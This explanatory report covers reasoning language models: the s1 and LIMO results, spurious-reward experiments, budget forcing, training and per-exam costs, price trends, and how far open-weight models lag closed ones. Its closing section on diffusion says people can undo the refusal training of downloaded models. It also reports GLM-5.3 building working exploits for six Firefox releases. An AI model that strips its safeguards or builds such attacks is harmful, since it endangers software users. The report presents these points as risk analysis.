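Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens used to pretrain the base model already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on s1K only activates this ability. Yang argues further that no later training can bring out a capability that pretraining did not supply. The s1 experiment does not establish this stronger claim, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already gone through instruction tuning before s1, and the skill may partly come from there.

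Good evidence supports the weaker claim that how well small datasets work depends on what the model already knows. *LIMO* (2025), from an independent project, reports fine-tuning the same base model on 817 examples and reaching 57.1% on AIME 2024, and 63.3% in a revised version. GAIR-NLP, the research group behind it, reports 44.6% on AIME 2025 for the 817-example model. The group's explanation is that the model must have the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the examples must demonstrate how to use it.

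LIMO's most quoted comparison is with a model that scored 6.5% on AIME 2024 after training on 100,000 NuminaMATH examples. NuminaMATH's solutions are short while LIMO's are long reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. A more useful experiment in *LIMO* kept the examples but changed the base model to an older Qwen1.5 model, also with 32 billion parameters, which reached only about 10%. Model size matters too. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured roughly 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1.

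All these base models are Qwen models. The obvious next test would be to fine-tune a Llama model of similar size on s1K, which the s1 experiments did not do. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved about half of AIME 2024, but it was trained on 800 times as many examples.

Indirect evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewards that carry no information about correctness cannot teach mathematics, so the model must already have been capable of most of this performance. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

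Even the training may be unnecessary. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. This fits the argument by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu that several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, compare their trained models with baselines that are too low. Part of an apparent gain in reasoning may then come from following the expected format better.

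Researchers disagree about what the random rewards activate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, sets out three explanations:

- Shao and colleagues think that the clipping step in GRPO amplifies habits the model already has, in particular Qwen's habit of reasoning in the form of computer code.
- Others point to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
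- A third group attributes the effect to the strength of the starting model. It finds the clipping bias too small to matter and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors contamination as the explanation and proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more weight to the starting model and the prompt. In its experiments, OLMo 2 was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and its final accuracy depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before them. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

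Memorized answers don't fully explain s1's results. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. s1.1 solved half of that exam and LIMO 44.6%, even though Alibaba had released their base model months before the exam took place. Memorization could still account for some of the AIME 2024 gain, especially since s1 without budget forcing solved 15 questions on that exam and 8 on AIME 2025. But the fine-tuned models had to work out most of the answers on the newer exam. The best available explanation is that fine-tuning activated reasoning ability the base model already had, although the quality of the traces also mattered. s1 and s1.1 share a base model and the same 1,000 questions, yet the choice of teacher made a difference of seven answers.

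### Where forcing stops helping

Most of the range in s1's graphs of accuracy against trace length comes from cutting traces short. Extending traces past the point where the model would have stopped raises accuracy from 50% to 57%, and the curve flattens after the program has blocked the end-of-thinking marker six times. Blocking it too often makes the model repeat itself in loops.

The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, sets another limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues asked for up to 512 reasoning steps, the model overran its window on 12 of the 30 questions and accuracy dropped sharply. Running 16 shorter attempts in parallel avoids this problem, and a majority vote over them can extend the gains. A search guided by a second model that scores partial solutions did better still, but running that model takes extra computation. Balachandran and colleagues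 likewise found that accuracy can keep rising with the logarithm of the computation if a good enough checker picks among the attempts.

The benefit of budget forcing can depend on the language. In *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 in 55 languages. Raising the budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens added about 20 points in English, or six questions, but an average of only 1.94 points in the other languages, and scores in Latvian and Romanian fell. At equal computation, budget forcing had no clear advantage over generating several answers and selecting one with a reward model.

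Longer traces can help a system that is allowed to decline to answer. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) tested s1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024 with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, and found that the models' confidence in their correct answers rose with the budget. When the models answered only if their confidence was above a high threshold, larger budgets produced more correct answers, although accuracy on the questions they answered sometimes fell.

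*Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, January 2026) took budget forcing much further, using the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from R1. It ran them on five tests, including AIME 2024, with limits ranging from 2 to 100 extra rounds of thinking and one setting with no limit. Average accuracy peaked at two extra rounds, with relative gains over normal generation of 6.9% for the smaller model and 9.0% for the larger one, and then declined.

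Min-Seek, an alternative to budget forcing, is based on the observation that correct reasoning tends to be shorter. The model keeps the question, its first reasoning trace and one extra round in memory. After each new round, the program keeps whichever is shorter, that round or the stored one. Because the memory stays small, the model can keep reasoning past its normal context window and runs faster than with budget forcing, which took 44.0% longer on the 7-billion-parameter model and 29.4% longer on the smaller one.

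With 100 or more rounds, Min-Seek kept the smaller model 13.7% above normal generation, about twice the best gain from forcing. The larger model's gain settled at just over 9.5%, barely above forcing's peak of 9.0%. Metel and colleagues generated only one answer per question at each setting, so a difference of half a percent is well within the noise. For the larger model, Min-Seek's main practical benefit is that users don't have to find the right number of rounds for each model.

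## What the scores cost and how fast they spread

A claim that a reasoning model was cheap can refer to the cost of training its base model, of training that model to reason, or of using the finished model. News reports often mixed these up. When R1 came out, many gave its cost as about $6 million, which was DeepSeek's figure for training the base model.

### What R1 cost to train

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the cost of adding reasoning, assuming that an Nvidia H800 GPU rents for $2 an hour:

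| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same cluster. R1's total training compute should include both runs because DeepSeek used R1-Zero's traces to start R1's training.

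The largest cost left out is the base model. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at the same rental price, which is 19 times the cost of adding reasoning. That sum leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The R1 table also excludes experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, the training of the six distilled models, salaries and hardware purchases. The $294,000 is roughly what a developer would spend to repeat a known training method on a base model it already had, if nothing went wrong.

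At the same $2 an hour, s1's 7 GPU hours would cost $14, again without the base model or the comparison runs.

### The price of sitting one exam

The cost of answering an AIME is close to

30 × (tokens per answer) × (price per output token),

since the questions themselves are short. According to DeepSeek's notes on R1-0528, its May 2025 update of R1, the original model averaged about 12,000 tokens per question on AIME 2025 and the update about 23,000. At launch DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. The o1 row below assumes that o1 writes as much as R1.

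| Model | Tokens per question | Tokens per exam | Cost per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 12,000 (assumed) | 360,000 | $21.60 |
| R1 | 12,000 | 360,000 | $0.79 |
| R1-0528 | 23,000 | 690,000 | $1.51 |

Averaging over 64 runs costs 64 times as much as one run, or about $50 for R1 and $1,380 for o1. A 64-sample majority vote costs the same, so a vote by a small model can easily cost more than a single attempt by a much larger one.

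Small models also tend to generate many tokens. Qwen3-4B averages about 22,300 per question on AIME 2025, or 669,000 for the exam, nearly twice as many as R1. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, about nine times as many as Qwen3-4B. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the parameters in use, so Qwen3-4B would need about a ninth of R1's computation per question if both generated the same number of tokens. Its longer output raises that to about a fifth. Qwen3-4B is still cheaper to run, and it runs on far more modest hardware.

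### How fast prices fell

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI on the cheapest way to reach a given score. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. On mathematics it fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year. At that rate, an exam that cost $0.79 with R1 would cost 4 or 5 cents a year later for the same score.

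Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. They warn against reading the figures as exact, because benchmarks only approximate what people pay for real work.

Another measure, cost-of-pass, shows a much slower decline on the AIME itself. It estimates the cost of a correct answer by dividing the price of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23 on AIME 2024. By the same formula, a correct answer on AIME 2025 cost about 5.8 cents with the updated R1-0528, up from 3.8 cents with the original R1, because the number of tokens nearly doubled while accuracy rose only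 from 70.0% to 87.5%.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a similar effect across the market, using an index of 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Excluding benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

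*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable of their day, has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This is compatible with the falling price of a given AIME score. A buyer satisfied with last year's score can get it for far less each year, but one who always takes the newest model may save nothing.

### When models passed 70, 80 and 90%

The table below lists the first prominent model of each kind to reach each mark, with the score its developer reported in brackets. None of the scores involved tools or, as far as the developers state, a majority vote. "Small" means at most 32 billion parameters, which a single high-end consumer graphics card can hold in compressed form. Dates are of public release, except for models already available when students sat AIME 2025, which are dated to that month, February 2025.

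| Exam and mark | Closed | Open-weight | Small open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 70% | o1, Dec 2024 (79.2) | R1, Jan 2025 (79.8) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Jan 2025 (72.6) |
| AIME 2024, 80% | o1 pro mode, Dec 2024 (86) | Qwen3-235B-A22B, Apr 2025 (85.7) | Qwen3-32B, Apr 2025 (81.4) |
| AIME 2024, 90% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 (92.0) | R1-0528, May 2025 (91.4) | gpt-oss-20b, Aug 2025 (92.1) |
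| AIME 2025, 70% | o1, Feb 2025 (79.2) | R1, Feb 2025 (70.0) | Qwen3-32B, Apr 2025 (72.9) |
| AIME 2025, 80% | o3-mini, Feb 2025 (86.5) | Qwen3-235B-A22B, Apr 2025 (81.5) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, Jul 2025 (85.0) |
| AIME 2025, 90% | o4-mini, Apr 2025 (92.7) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, Jul 2025 (92.3) | gpt-oss-20b, Aug 2025 (91.7) |

Open models followed closed ones by zero to four months, and small open models did so by one to five months. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an even smaller 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1-0528, that scored 76.3% on AIME 2025. In August Qwen's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 reached 81.3%. By then the questions had been public for six months, so these scores are weaker evidence than R1's.

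Individual lags depend heavily on the choice of mark. R1 missed 80% on AIME 2024 by 0.2 points. If it had scored 80.0%, the lag at that mark would have been one month instead of four. The lags also depend on whether a model is dated by its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score of 96.7% on AIME 2024, but did not release it until April 2025. R1-0528 passed 90% two months after the first publicly available closed model did, and five months after OpenAI announced o3's score.

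By late 2025, open-weight models were scoring close to the maximum on AIME 2025. OpenAI reported 92.5% for gpt-oss-120b without tools and 97.9% with them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, scored 94.5% without tools and 99.1% when it could run Python.

In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its open-weight GLM-5 scored 92.7% on the first of the two 2026 AIME papers, compared with 93.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 90.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One question on a 15-question paper is worth 6.7 percentage points, so these models are effectively level, and the AIME can no longer show whether the best open models trail the best closed ones.

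### Does the lag on the AIME measure the lag in ability?

Broader tests can still show a difference between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The table lists developers' AIME 2025 scores, without tools, alongside values from the index's May 2026 edition.

| Model | Weights | Release | AIME 2025 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
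| o3-mini (high effort) | Closed | Jan 2025 | 86.5 | 141.6 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | Closed | Apr 2025 | 92.7 | 146.9 |
| R1-0528 | Open | May 2025 | 87.5 | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Aug 2025 | 92.5 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Closed | Aug 2025 | 94.6 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | Nov 2025 | 94.5 | 145.6 |

R1-0528 came out four months after o3-mini and is close to it on both measures. The later open models compare better with closed models on the AIME than on the index. gpt-oss-120b matches o4-mini on the AIME but is nearer to o3-mini on the index, and Kimi K2 Thinking matches GPT-5 on the AIME but is below o4-mini on the index. The index values are uncertain (the interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135.3 to 148.0), so any single comparison is weak evidence. Open models would be expected to show this pattern if their developers concentrated on mathematics, or if the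 AIME was too easy to separate the leading models.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that leading open models as a group lagged by an average of three months. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months for the period since January. It also put the gap at 7 index points in October and 8 in May, but these may not be on the same scale. In October it compared 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which is only 2.7 points in the May edition, so the estimates in months are easier to compare.

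Another 2026 analysis, covering 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on benchmarks whose questions are private. The researchers set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

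Contamination and training aimed at particular tests would both produce this pattern, because they raise scores more on public questions. They may not explain all of it. The private benchmarks also cover different skills, and some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make closed models look further ahead.

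New problems written for a mathematics contest also showed a wide gap. In September 2025 the AIMO Prize, a fund that rewards open models for olympiad-level mathematics, published a comparison of models on 50 problems that could not have been in their training data. An early version of o3 solved more than 90% of them at its highest computing setting, while the best single open entry solved about two-thirds. Contest rules limited the open entries to four modest GPUs and five hours for the whole set, so the gap partly reflects hardware.

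Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are longer for cybersecurity than Epoch's general estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from the short tasks. On the network attacks, which require a model to plan over many steps, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

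In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's own cyber index. The two cyber estimates may disagree less than they seem to, because they measure the lag differently. AISI counted from one model's release to another's, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's figure as the distance between the best open model "today" and earlier closed ones. A lag counted to the present grows until the next open release, and GLM-5.3 had been out since at least August.

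Researchers also disagree about the trend. AISI found that the cyber gap was narrowing, while Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, found that the overall gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed set of benchmarks misleads because each test reflects the period in which it was made. It claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that closed models sell. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but the distinction between benchmark scores and economically valuable work is useful, because R1 nearly closed the gap on contest mathematics more than a year before open models became strong competitors at long coding tasks.

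The AIME lag of zero to four months is therefore best read as the lag for short problems with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning and distillation best. For less familiar or longer tasks, most of the estimates are about four to ten months.

### Arguments about diffusion

The short lags led many people to conclude that no company can keep an AI capability to itself for long, partly because a developer cannot recall released weights. AISI points out that developers of closed models can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that releasing the weights permanently ends these options. People who have the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

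*DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the model's inherent safety was moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and that its safety rating was higher when a separate risk-control system screened the conversation. People who download R1 can leave that system out.

The argument also applies to closed models, because a student model trained on a teacher's outputs can gain some of the teacher's skill. s1 was trained on reasoning traces from Gemini, a closed model. Open teachers make this easier. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's student built on the same base scored 86.0% after training on R1-0528's traces. DeepSeek released that student in the same week as R1-0528. Closed developers can make copying harder by hiding the traces, as OpenAI did with o1, but their customers still see the answers.

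Open models that run on a consumer GPU widen access further. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the best of these trail the frontier by a year or less. Hosted open models can also be cheap. In AISI's tests, a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

For dangerous skills, the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case from October 2026. GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is much more direct evidence of risk than an AIME score, because the exam requires neither hacking nor carrying out a long plan.

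The cheap methods all start from an expensive base model, and distillation also needs a capable teacher, which limits how freely such skills can spread. A group that could afford only s1's $14 of training could not have trained Qwen2.5-32B, the model s1 started from. If the few companies that publish strong base models stopped, existing copies would remain in use, but small projects would have no new ones to build on.

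The need for chips also limits the spread. Epoch AI estimates that R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b each took 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and its speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Open developers came within months of the frontier with perhaps a thirteenth or less of the computation, which supports the case for diffusion, but only well-funded organisations can train at even that scale. Running the largest models also takes a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 needs 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

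Published lags also leave out closed models that no outsider has tested. A comparison of released models would have missed o3 for four months after OpenAI announced it. Future lags may also differ from past ones. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.
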